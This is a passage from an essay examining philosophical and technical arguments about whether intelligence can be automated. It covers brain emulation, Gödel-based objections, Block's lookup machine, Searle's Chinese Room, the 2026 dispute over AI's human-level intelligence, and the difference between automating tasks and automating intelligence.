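| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% of the brain | Very large simulations with simplified neurons |

Biologists published the wiring of the worm C. elegans in 1986, and nearly forty years later nobody had faithfully emulated its 302 neurons. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but it leaves out much of what determines how strongly they affect each other. Recording the cells in action would help, but no one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and the figure for the worm is about half.

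Computing power is a smaller obstacle than working out what to simulate. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple simulation of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ calculations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single leading chip can calculate that fast, but it has only 0.288 terabytes of memory, so the simulation would need at least four to seven chips.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are much bigger and more tangled than a larva's. The images would fill at least 100 million 20-terabyte hard drives before compression. Progress has been slow partly because fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Chalmers could still be right about the coming centuries, but brain emulation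 is not a good reason to expect human-level AI within a few years.

### Getting the result by another route

Copying the brain is only one way to get a machine to do what people do. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, use sorting to show that very different processes can solve the same problem, whether they run in a brain, a computer or a system of water pipes. Bubble sort and merge sort produce the same sorted list, but bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, may need 499,500 comparisons to sort 1,000 items. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, never needs more than 8,977.

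In chess, a grandmaster considers a modest number of promising moves, while Stockfish examines millions of positions a second. Stockfish's programmers didn't need to know how grandmasters think, and copying that thinking would probably have produced a weaker program.

For the same reason, limits on neuroscience do not necessarily limit AI. In *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, Ozkirli (2025) argues that reliably matching behaviour with measurements of the brain may be impossible. If so, neuroscientists may never explain how a translator's brain produces a sentence, but a machine can translate without that explanation.

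A faithful emulation of a person would handle an unfamiliar task much as that person would, because the same causes would be at work. A machine built another way has no such guarantee, so people have to test whether its success carries over to new tasks.

### The objection from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. For any such set, he showed how to construct a sentence that in effect means "these rules cannot prove this sentence". If the rules are consistent, they can't prove the sentence, so it is true.

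The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 and 1994 used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that human mathematical insight goes beyond computation. They argued that a machine following a fixed set of rules can't prove the Gödel sentence for those rules, but a mathematician can see that it is true. Giving the machine the sentence as an extra axiom doesn't help, because the enlarged set of rules has a new unprovable sentence, which the mathematician can also see is true. They concluded that the mathematician is not such a machine. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) still counts this argument as evidence against the view that the mind is a computer.

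This is an objection only to the computability claim. Penrose accepts the physical claim, since he thinks the brain uses a physical process that no computer can reproduce.

The argument's weak point is that the mathematician sees only that the sentence is true if the rules are consistent, which the machine can also prove. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent, and even experts get this wrong. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, published the first volume of a system he believed was sound in 1893, and Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it in 1902. Rules that captured a whole human mind would be far longer than Frege's, and nobody could be sure that they were consistent, especially since human minds may well be inconsistent.

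*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) concedes that if a finite formal system can model human mathematical reasoning, the same limits apply to people as to language models. The theorem alone therefore doesn't separate people from machines, although this doesn't refute Lucas, who would deny that any such system can model human reasoning. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made the point in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, and Lucas can't consistently say so, but nobody would infer that he is less intelligent than they are.

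The objection also has little to do with automation. Hardly any job involves proving the Gödel sentence of one's own reasoning, and in 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics despite the theorem.

### The objection from skill and the body

In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), a new edition of his 1972 book, Hubert Dreyfus argued that intelligent behaviour can be orderly without following rules. A learner driver might use a rule such as changing gear at 20 miles an hour, but an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the engine and adjusts for a hill or a heavy load without consulting any rule.

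Dreyfus was writing mainly about programs in which people had spelled out facts and rules by hand. His objection therefore applies to the feasibility claim for that method, where it was largely right, but it doesn't refute the computability claim. A neural network follows exact rules when it multiplies and adds numbers, but it need not contain any rule about when to change gear. A computer can therefore acquire skill even if skill doesn't consist of rules.

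Dreyfus also thought that people know what is relevant in a situation because they have bodies, needs and emotions, and that a neural network would have to share these to generalise as people do. Language-model agents are evidence against the strong version of this view, because they write, program and plan without bodies. They can probably do this because people put into words much of what they learn through their senses. Similarly, someone blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are red and that red clashes with pink.

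The objection is stronger for skills that people don't write about. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse from small changes in colour and breathing, and if nobody records those changes, a model can't learn them from text. This is an obstacle to automating some intellectual tasks, but developers could collect the missing data with cameras and sensors, so it doesn't prove that a machine needs a human body.

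### The objection from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics but conclude that AGI will never be possible. They think engineers can't even build a machine with the general abilities of a crow. Their argument, slightly shortened, goes like this:

1. AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to a human's.
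2. The only way to engineer that is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the brain is one.
5. So AGI is impossible.

They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Their argument is against the feasibility claim, but because they apply it to any software anyone might ever invent, they are in effect arguing against the computability claim too.

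Landgrebe and Smith are right that some systems are unpredictable. One example is repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3 gives 0.84, then 0.5376. Starting from 0.3000001 gives almost the same numbers at first, but the difference roughly doubles each round on average, and after about 25 rounds the two series are unrelated. A slight error in measuring the starting point would therefore soon make predictions useless.

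However, a computer can easily produce a series of the same kind. Weather models can simulate realistic storms even though they can't predict whether it will rain in London on a given afternoon three months from now. Similarly, an artificial doctor would only have to make diagnoses at least as good as a human doctor's, without predicting what a particular doctor would say next. So the third premise requires too much, unless the goal is an exact copy of one person.

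The second premise is even more doubtful, for the reason chess and sorting illustrate. Landgrebe and Smith say that elsewhere in the book they reject the alternatives to emulation, but under the task definition they would have to show that every other method fails, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Developers created language models without first finding equations that predict the brain, and they can't predict exactly what their models will write without running them.

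Later events also count against the book. One of its chapters argues that machines will never master human language, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months after the book was published. Landgrebe and Smith can maintain that such systems don't understand what they write, but that objection doesn't show that the systems can't do the tasks.

### The objection from intractable learning

Van Rooij and colleagues use a mathematical proof to argue against only the feasibility claim. They don't dispute the physical claim, and they grant the computability claim for the sake of argument.

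In one thought experiment, an engineer named Dr. Ingenia wants to use machine learning to build a human-like AI from examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If two of ten possible behaviours in a situation are human-like, guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time, so a program that succeeded 21 per cent of the time would be enough.

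The proof connects this task to another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives a supply of questions with yes-or-no answers and is promised that either a short, fast program answers every question correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which is true. In 2022, Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable under standard assumptions.

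Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. One could give it the questions and answers, let it produce a program, and try the program on new questions. If the program did better than chance, a good short program must exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, there would almost certainly be none. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia's method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like only until someone tests it properly.

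Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. The proof requires a method that works on any examples a fast process could generate, but Ingenia only needs one that works on human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. For instance, a person's chess moves obey the rules of chess.

Suppose a lamp is controlled by a panel of 100 switches. In one version, the lamp copies one of the switches. After watching 15 random settings, an observer has a better than 99 per cent chance of knowing which one, because each setting eliminates about half of the wrong candidates. In another version, a short program scrambles the settings with a secret 128-bit key, and the result determines whether the lamp lights. A short program could predict the lamp perfectly in both versions, but in the second the lamp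 seems random to anyone without the key. The theorem establishes that no method can quickly learn every case of this general kind, but not whether human behaviour is more like the copied switch or the secret key.

Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would imply that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet is intractable, though neural networks learned to do this years ago. It would even imply that learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255 is intractable. The step from the theorem to the conclusion must therefore be wrong.

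One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can follow any procedure, including encryption, so some human behaviour is like the secret key. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited memories and carry out such procedures with pen and paper. If the examples include the intermediate steps, learning may become easy. If they leave out a secret key, the failure to learn isn't very interesting, because a bank clerk who doesn't know the key can't predict the encrypted message either.

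A repaired proof would also need to define "human-like" mathematically and account for learning methods' built-in preferences for some patterns over others, which can make an otherwise hopeless search manageable. No one has done this, but as Guerzhoy acknowledges, no one has proved that human-like behaviour is easy to learn either. I think the proof gives us no reason to change our view of the feasibility claim. Even a sound proof about imitating people would not rule out machines that do people's tasks in an unfamiliar way, as Stockfish does in chess.

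### What evidence would count against the claim

If neuroscientists found brain cells that fired with no physical cause, or in a way that violated known physical laws, that would be strong evidence against the physical claim. They haven't, and a century of evidence from injuries, drugs and electrical stimulation fits the claim well.

A task that people do reliably and no program can do would be evidence against the computability claim. Turing proved in 1936, for example, that no computer program can always tell whether another program, however long, will eventually stop. If some people could always tell, human thinking would have to involve more than computation. Nobody seems to have this ability, and mathematicians can't always tell even for quite short programs.

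Most of the real disagreement is about the feasibility claim. Guerzhoy sorted well-known arguments against language models by the kind of limit they involve and found that a surprising number depend on whether a model could learn a task from a realistic amount of data. If AI stopped improving on a group of important tasks despite much more data and computing power and several new methods, that would be evidence against the claim.

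Slow improvement could be enough to keep a task from being automated. Suppose that halving a system's error rate on the task always takes 100 times as much computing power. Reducing the rate from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent would require halving it between six and seven times, which would take about 20 trillion times as much computing power. Unless somebody found a better method, the system would keep improving but never become reliable enough to use.

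Some intellectual tasks can be automated, because machines already do them. Pocket calculators do arithmetic, Stockfish plays chess, and language-model agents do a large and growing number of tasks on computers. None of these systems copies the brain, which is evidence that engineers don't need to copy it. Whether automation is feasible remains an open question only for tasks that no machine can yet do.

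### Offering the easy claim as proof of the hard one

Even if the brain is just a physical machine, it doesn't follow that building an artificial one is only a matter of time, though people often argue that it does. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor on this kind of reasoning: "possible in principle bakes no bread". Nuclear fusion has powered the Sun for more than four billion years, so it is physically possible, but after more than seventy years of research no power station runs on it.

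The mistake can make someone far too confident. Suppose a person is 99 per cent sure of the physical claim, 95 per cent sure of the computability claim if the physical claim is true, and 50 per cent sure that people will find the right programs within 20 years if such programs exist. They should then be about 47 per cent sure of all three claims (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.5). If they argue only about souls and magic, which concern the physical claim, they may end up feeling 99 per cent sure of all three because nobody challenged the other two.

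Leahy and colleagues mostly avoid this mistake because they base their forecast on the tasks that AI has already mastered. Those tasks are the right kind of evidence for the feasibility claim, and they are most convincing if the remaining tasks resemble them.

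## Deciding whether it matters how a task is solved

Under the task definition, a machine that gets the same results as a person by a completely different method is as intelligent as the person. Many philosophers disagree, because a system might produce all the right answers in a way that involves no intelligence.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, explains the disagreement by asking what people can fake. A boy can fake a cold to stay home from school, because a cold is a hidden infection and the coughing is only a symptom. But someone who chats for an hour in perfect Italian can't be faking fluency, because fluency is just the ability to do that. People who judge intelligence by results think it is like fluency, while their critics think that, like a cold, it is something hidden whose outward signs can be faked.

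### Ryle and Turing on performance

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle treated intelligence much like fluency in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He rejected the idea that an intelligent act is an ordinary act with hidden thinking behind it. If a chess move were intelligent only because the player had first thought about it intelligently, that thinking would need earlier intelligent thinking to guide it, and so on without end.

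Ryle looked at how someone performs in a range of situations. One good chess move may be luck, but a good player also copes with new positions and corrects mistakes. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) quotes Ryle as saying that the inquiry is not into causes but into "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents". The task definition fits this approach well because it also refers to a capacity.

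In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes his prediction that in about fifty years an average judge would have at most a 70 per cent chance of getting it right after five minutes. Machines took longer than he expected to reach that level, but in 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute tests mistook the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time.

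Turing thought that passing his imitation game was good evidence of thinking, but he didn't think that every thinking machine would pass. A person who tried to imitate a machine would fail because their arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, and a machine might likewise think so differently from people that it is bad at imitating them.

Judges can also be too generous. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychotherapist by reacting to keywords. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The task definition partly avoids this problem, because whether a proof is correct or a chess game is won doesn't depend on how charming the solver seems.

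### Block's machine

Block set aside the problem of gullible judges by supposing that we could define a sensible reply precisely. He then imagined a machine that always replies sensibly. Its programmers write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would say.

When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on. It can reply sensibly to anything, but its programmers thought of every reply, including any clever puns, and Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster".

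Nobody could build this machine. An hour of typing at 50 keystrokes a minute produces a string of 3,000 characters. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^3,000 possible strings, or about 10^4,294. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms (Norvig, 2016, *On the (Small) Number of Atoms in the Universe*).

Most of those strings are gibberish. Block got a smaller estimate by assuming that an hour-long conversation has 100 sentences, with 10^15 meaningful choices for each, which gives 10^1,500 conversations. He also described a smaller version that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might type. If the judge does half of the typing, this version still has to cover about 27^1,500, or 10^2,147, strings.

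Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because a definition has to be right about every possible case. If someone defines a square as a shape with four equal sides, a slanted diamond proves the definition wrong, even if nobody has ever drawn one. In the same way, if intelligence is defined as the capacity to reply sensibly, the mere possibility of a machine with this capacity but no intelligence proves the definition wrong.

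The example also challenges the task definition. Block aimed it at a definition based on capacity, and he argued that the same method could work for more than conversation. Senses can register only a finite number of different inputs in a limited time, so a robot could in principle look up an action for anything it might see or hear.

Adding requirements about behaviour doesn't exclude Block's machine. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, want a definition that testers can apply entirely from the outside. They accept that a lookup table can have perfect skill without intelligence, so they also require learning, knowledge and reasoning. But Block's machine would appear to learn, because its stored conversations include some where the judge invents a card game, explains the rules and plays ten hands, and Aunt Bertha improves as she plays.

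Block accepted that machines could be intelligent without thinking as people do. He said it would be chauvinist to call Martians unintelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours. He wanted to exclude only processes that are too simple, or that merely pass on someone else's intelligence. In one of his examples, Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones is certain to score one point out of two, either from two draws or from a win and a loss. That is an excellent result against such opponents, but it isn't evidence that Jones is good at chess.

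In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) thinks people dismiss the lookup table too quickly. Suppose researchers had a program that modelled a human mind well enough to count as intelligent. Another program could turn it into a table by working out its reply to every possible input in advance. McDermott argues that the table might be a faster version of the intelligent program. Someone could answer that all the thinking took place while the table was being filled in, but that would not change what the table can do.

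Few people share McDermott's doubts, and Block's example does seem to show that the task definition doesn't capture what "intelligence" ordinarily means. But the definition can still describe what a machine can do, since Block's machine would be able to hold the conversation.

### Limiting the memory

One way to exclude the machine is to limit its resources. Block credits this idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wanted to count sensible replies as intelligent only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work.

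Block answered that anyone who argues this has accepted his main point, because how much a system searches is a fact about its inner process. He also thought the limit would be hard to set, because human brains may only postpone the explosion. A strict limit might therefore exclude people, while a loose one might allow some version of his machine.

Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle, but asks what good behaviour can prove in the actual universe. He starts with a partly red dartboard. If 75 of 100 randomly thrown darts land on red, red probably covers more than half of the board. Similarly, a machine that can handle only half of all possible conversations has less than about a 1 in 500 chance of doing well in more than 75 of 100 randomly chosen ones, and less than about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of doing well in more than 750 of 1,000.

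A machine that relied on memory would therefore need to have stored at least half of all possible conversations. English carries about one bit per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible conversations. Shieber generously assumes the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits, or about 2⁶⁶⁴. Storing conversations of some 664 characters, or about 130 words, would exhaust that capacity, and a conversation of that length takes about 40 seconds at 200 words a minute.

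*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) reduced the limit on how long a memorizing machine could keep up a conversation to about 27 seconds, because a machine the size of the universe couldn't fetch its replies in time even at the speed of light. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit of storage in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

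The same reasoning applies to language models. A two-terabyte model has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or about 2⁴⁴. If it only looked up stored conversations, it would run out after about 44 characters, or nine words. Language models can converse sensibly for thousands of words, so they must be doing something else.

A system that doesn't store every answer need not be intelligent, and Shieber says that other arguments against Turing's test might still succeed. A system could store some answers and work out the rest. The chess program Stockfish can do this with tables that give the outcome of every position with seven or fewer pieces. The tables cover more than 400 trillion positions and take up about 18 terabytes. With more pieces on the board, Stockfish has to search.

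The calculation also assumes that judges pick conversations at random from all possible ones. Real judges tend to ask about similar things, so a machine with good answers to common questions could do much better in the test than outside it. A limit on memory therefore rules out a pure lookup table, but it doesn't guarantee that a machine that passes the test will also succeed at unfamiliar tasks.

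### Searle's Chinese Room

John Searle made a different argument in 1980. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle follows the rules, which match symbols purely by shape, and passes out answers so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, even though he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this, and concluded that running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

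The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics replied that his brain would then be running two systems, and that the one that speaks English needn't know what the other understands.

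Other critics suggested connecting the program to cameras and robot arms, so that its symbol for a hamburger would be linked to real hamburgers. Searle said the camera would only send more symbols into the room. Others proposed a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thought he could run the same simulation by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and that neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

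Dennett and others objected that the Chinese room seems obviously stupid only because people picture a man shuffling a few cards. If a language model does 200 billion calculations for each word, a man doing one per second without a break would need about 6,300 years to produce a single word. Our intuitions about such a strange system aren't good evidence that it lacks understanding, though this doesn't prove that it understands anything.

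Dennett also thought that competence doesn't have to come from comprehension. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, which leaves more food for itself, without knowing why it does so. A pocket calculator does arithmetic without knowing what a number is. Dennett called this "competence without comprehension". He believed that comprehension comes in degrees, and that brains build it from many small competences that involve no comprehension on their own. If so, the man in the room may be like a single brain cell, and his lack of understanding is only weak evidence about whether the whole system understands.

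Searle's argument is about understanding, so it doesn't affect the task-based definition of intelligence. He assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker, which means a fast enough room could run a Chinese helpline. Arguments that machines have no consciousness don't affect the definition either, for the same reason. Block's argument does, because it is about intelligence itself.

Even if a machine doesn't understand its work, it may still be able to do it. Doing the work well also doesn't prove that the machine has experiences.

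### The 2026 dispute over whether AI is already intelligent

In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that it does. They used an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They argued, as quoted by Daily Nous, that when we judge other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads", and that we should treat machines the same way.

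Chen and colleagues used three levels of evidence, according to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego. The lowest level includes adequate conversation. The expert level includes winning gold medals in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues thought the leading models had reached the first two levels. AI has since solved famous mathematical problems, which is at least a start on the third.

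They also denied that intelligence requires a body or goals of one's own. People would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only from its radio messages, and an oracle that spoke only when asked a question could still be intelligent. Both conclusions also follow from the task definition.

A few days later, the philosopher Edward Feser replied in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) that Chen and colleagues never say what intelligence is. He calls their definition circular, because a "cognitive" task seems to mean one that requires intelligence. The task definition is less open to this complaint because it identifies intellectual tasks by where their difficulty lies. Anyone who finds that too vague can replace "intellectual tasks" with a list of tasks.

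Feser also thinks the definition is too broad. He compares it to defining gold as a yellow metal, which would include pyrite. In his view, calculators and chess programs only imitate intelligence. He says skill in mathematics and language results from intelligence but isn't what intelligence consists of, just as water's clarity results from its chemistry but isn't what makes it water. He thinks intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another.

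He says we already know that AI can't do this because we know what kind of methods it uses, just as we know that stage magicians aren't doing real magic. In his view, AI responds to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. More data may remove the mistakes that give it away, but would only make the imitation more convincing.

Feser is right that a list of successes can't prove that a machine has intelligence in his sense. But a jeweller can easily tell pyrite from gold, because pyrite is only about a quarter as dense, whereas the imitation Feser describes might pass every test. A commenter on his post asked whether there was anything in particular that computers could never do because they lack intelligence. Feser names no such task in his argument, so it places no limit on automation. A simulated storm gets nobody wet, but some imitations are as good as the original. A simulated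 calculation gives a real answer, and burglars could use a plan from a program that only imitates planning.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and machines alike. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, whereas we know that developers train language models to predict text. Vannacci thinks this already explains what the models do, so we needn't suppose they are intelligent. But if a known mechanism ruled out intelligence, people would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Knowing how developers trained a model also doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem.

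Yudkowsky and Soares write on their If Anyone Builds It website that their case doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is "really" a general intelligence. They say that "it does what it does" and that later systems will do more. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a similar point when he compared asking whether machines can think to asking whether submarines can swim. A submarine can sink a ship whether or not we call its movement swimming.

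This answers Searle and Feser well, but it is a less complete answer to someone who doubts that later systems will be able to do more. If current systems rely heavily on memorisation, as Yudkowsky and Soares think possible, that affects what we should expect them to do next.

### When the process predicts the result

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues in a comment on Daily Nous that anyone who infers intelligence from behaviour should use everything they know about the system. A quick look is usually enough to recognise real fruit in a shop, but not if we know that many people have been making convincing copies. Marcus similarly objects in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues rely on benchmarks, which measure specific abilities under controlled conditions.

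For a forecast, how a system solves a task matters mainly as evidence of how it will perform on new tasks, as with the student who had memorised the practice answers. Suppose one program stores the answer to every sum of two three-digit numbers, and another adds column by column and carries. Both get all 900 × 900 = 810,000 sums right. With four-digit numbers, the first program always fails, while the second still gets every sum right. Someone could discover this difference by reading the programs, but not by testing them on three-digit numbers.

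Neel Nanda and colleagues found a real example in 2023. They trained a small neural network to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours instead of 12, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first the network memorised those sums and failed on most of the others. After much more training, it quite suddenly got the others right. The researchers examined its inner workings and found that it had learned to treat the numbers as rotations. This general method had started to form well before the network's scores on new sums improved.

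Pocket calculators can do sums that nobody has tried before because they use a general method. Stockfish also computes most of its moves, but neither method works outside its own field. The language-model agent is harder to judge. It is far too small to be a lookup table, and the best agents have solved problems that were new to everyone, which is strong evidence that they don't rely only on memory. But they have also been trained heavily on common tasks, so their success on those is weaker evidence that they can solve unfamiliar ones.

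How much we learn by looking inside a system depends on what else we can find out about it. Suppose we think a system is equally likely to rely on a general method, which would succeed on 90 per cent of unfamiliar tasks, or on practised patterns, which would succeed on 20 per cent. We should give it a 55 per cent chance of succeeding on the next unfamiliar task. Learning which process it uses would change that to 90 or 20 per cent. But if we had already watched it succeed on nine out of ten unfamiliar tasks, we could be almost certain that it uses the general method, and we would learn little more by looking inside.

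Examining how a system works is most useful when nobody can test it on the real task beforehand. The owners of a nuclear power station can't cause a real meltdown to find out whether an automated operator would cope with one. They can run simulations, but the operator may have learned something that works only in the simulator, and examining its inner workings might be the only way to discover that in time.

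## Judging whether automated tasks add up to automated intelligence

Step 3 of the argument goes from automating intellectual tasks to automating intelligence. Whether this follows depends on which tasks people mean. An office manager who says "we've automated our work" could mean that software now handles the 200 kinds of task in the procedures manual. The manager could also mean that software will handle any task that comes in, or that it can learn a new kind of work as a new employee would.

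### From a list to a capacity

If the manager means only the tasks in the manual, very little follows about whether intelligence has been automated. The software may fail at a 201st task, and it may be 200 separate programs, with no single system to call intelligent. Somebody still has to recognize that a letter is a complaint and not an invoice, and send it to the right program. That is an intellectual task too, and if the manual doesn't mention it, the office still needs a person to do it.

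If the manager means any intellectual task that may arise, the claim already implies that the software is intelligent by the task definition. The hard part is finding out whether the claim is true.

The conclusion also follows if the software can learn new tasks as well as a person can. New graduates can't yet do most of what their jobs will require, but they have the capacity because they can learn to do it. The software must also be able to learn from as little material as a person does, because software that needs 10,000 worked examples can't learn a task that comes up five times a year.

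Success on a list is still evidence about tasks outside it. Suppose testers draw 300 tasks at random from everything the office deals with in a year, and the software gets them all right. If it failed on 1 per cent of tasks, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of doing this (0.99³⁰⁰), so its failure rate is probably lower. But this inference holds only if the tasks are a random sample of those that will arise. The tasks in a manual are not a random sample, because they were common enough for someone to write down, and such tasks are usually the easiest to automate.

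Connor Leahy's account of running a company is ambiguous in this way. Talking to people, reasoning about the economy and making decisions are abilities broad enough that a machine with all of them could do almost anything an executive does. But someone who reads them as a list of separate, already familiar tasks will find that inference weak.

### Ovens, toasters and chocolate rabbits

*Automated intelligence is not AI* (Grace, 2020) gives examples of machines that remove the need for thought without doing any thinking. Someone toasting bread over a fire has to watch it, judge how brown it is and move it. A toaster just holds the bread at the right distance from a predictable heat for the right time. People clean ovens by looking at the stains and planning how to remove them, but a self-cleaning oven just gets very hot. Carving a rabbit out of chocolate takes knowledge of rabbits, but anyone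 who can pour chocolate into a rabbit-shaped tin can make one without it.

All these devices produce the result without a person doing the thinking, which is all that automating a task requires. But nobody would call the tin intelligent. Even if a kitchen had so many of these devices that working in it took hardly any thought, it would contain no more intelligence than before.

A defender of step 3 can reply that a toaster replaces the task instead of doing it. A machine that did the work of the person at the fire would have to sense the bread and the flames and decide when to turn the slice. The toaster's designers removed the need for those decisions by changing the surroundings.

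That is true of toasters, but the reply depends on how a machine gets its result, which isn't part of the task definition. Varying the task is a better way to make the same distinction. Suppose the person and the toaster both do well on 100 standard slices. On 100 slices that include frozen bread, thick crusts and raisin loaf, the person might get 95 right and the toaster 60. The results alone now separate the skill from the tool, because the test includes the variety that the person can handle.

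Grace also explains that people first use flexible intelligence, because it is useful for everything, and pay for a special tool only when the same problem keeps coming up. A tool that costs £20,000 to design and saves 50p worth of thought per use pays for itself after 40,000 uses, so it is worth designing for a task as common as making toast but not for a problem that arises twice.

Measuring automation by share of working hours can make it look more complete than it is. In an economy with 1,000 kinds of intellectual task, the 50 most common might take up 80 per cent of working hours. Fifty well-designed tools, one for each of these tasks, would then automate 80 per cent of the work but only 5 per cent of the kinds of task.

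### What chess turned out to show

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, suggested in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. This was a reasonable guess because all good chess players at the time were people. Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

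Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. According to Susskind (2026), in *Economics and Artificial Intelligence*, the machine calculated 330 million moves a second, while Kasparov could consider at most 110 on any turn. Three researchers had assumed that chess would require the same things of a machine as it does of a person.

When a machine masters a task, either the machine is more general than people thought or the task needs less generality than they thought. People can't tell which from the success alone. With Deep Blue, they could tell that chess needed less generality than they had thought, because they knew how the machine worked and could see that it did nothing but play chess.

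Susskind, an economist, draws a lesson more favorable to the argument. He sees Deep Blue as an example of what he calls the "Pragmatist Revolution", in which researchers stopped copying people and began to judge machines by how well they performed a task, not by how they did it. Leading economists had thought that driving, diagnosing illness and identifying a bird from a glimpse were hard to automate because they assumed that a machine would have to think as people do. Machines now do all three. Susskind therefore recommends assuming that AI will keep taking over tasks, instead of trying to identify tasks it could never do.

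Susskind's history is good evidence that the list of automated tasks will keep growing, but weaker evidence for a general machine, since an app that recognises birds can't diagnose a patient. His account would also fit a world that had a separate excellent system for every known task, but where people still had to deal with anything new.

### Automation and autonomy

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks cognitive automation and cognitive autonomy differ in kind. In *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, he describes automation as putting human skills and concepts into software, either by writing rules or by training on many examples. An autonomous artificial mind would set its own goals and adapt to situations its makers never foresaw. He compares automation to an animated cartoon, which can look alive in every scene the animators planned but, unlike a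 living thing, can't carry on without a script.

Chollet's main example is the driverless car. Companies had spent about $100 billion on it over ten years, roughly half the inflation-adjusted cost of the Apollo programme, and had written millions of lines of code, but at the time the cars could handle only a controlled subset of driving situations. He thinks progress is this slow and expensive when a system can't adapt and engineers have to prepare it for each difficulty.

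Chollet's essay treats setting one's own goals and adapting to the unknown as parts of the same thing, but the task definition requires only adaptation. He also wrote it when AI had, as he put it, no ability to adapt to situations it wasn't designed for. That is no longer true, since the best models of 2026 can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. But his test of adaptability is still a good one, because a long list of successes doesn't show whether a system can adapt or is only following a thorough script.

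### One model for many tasks

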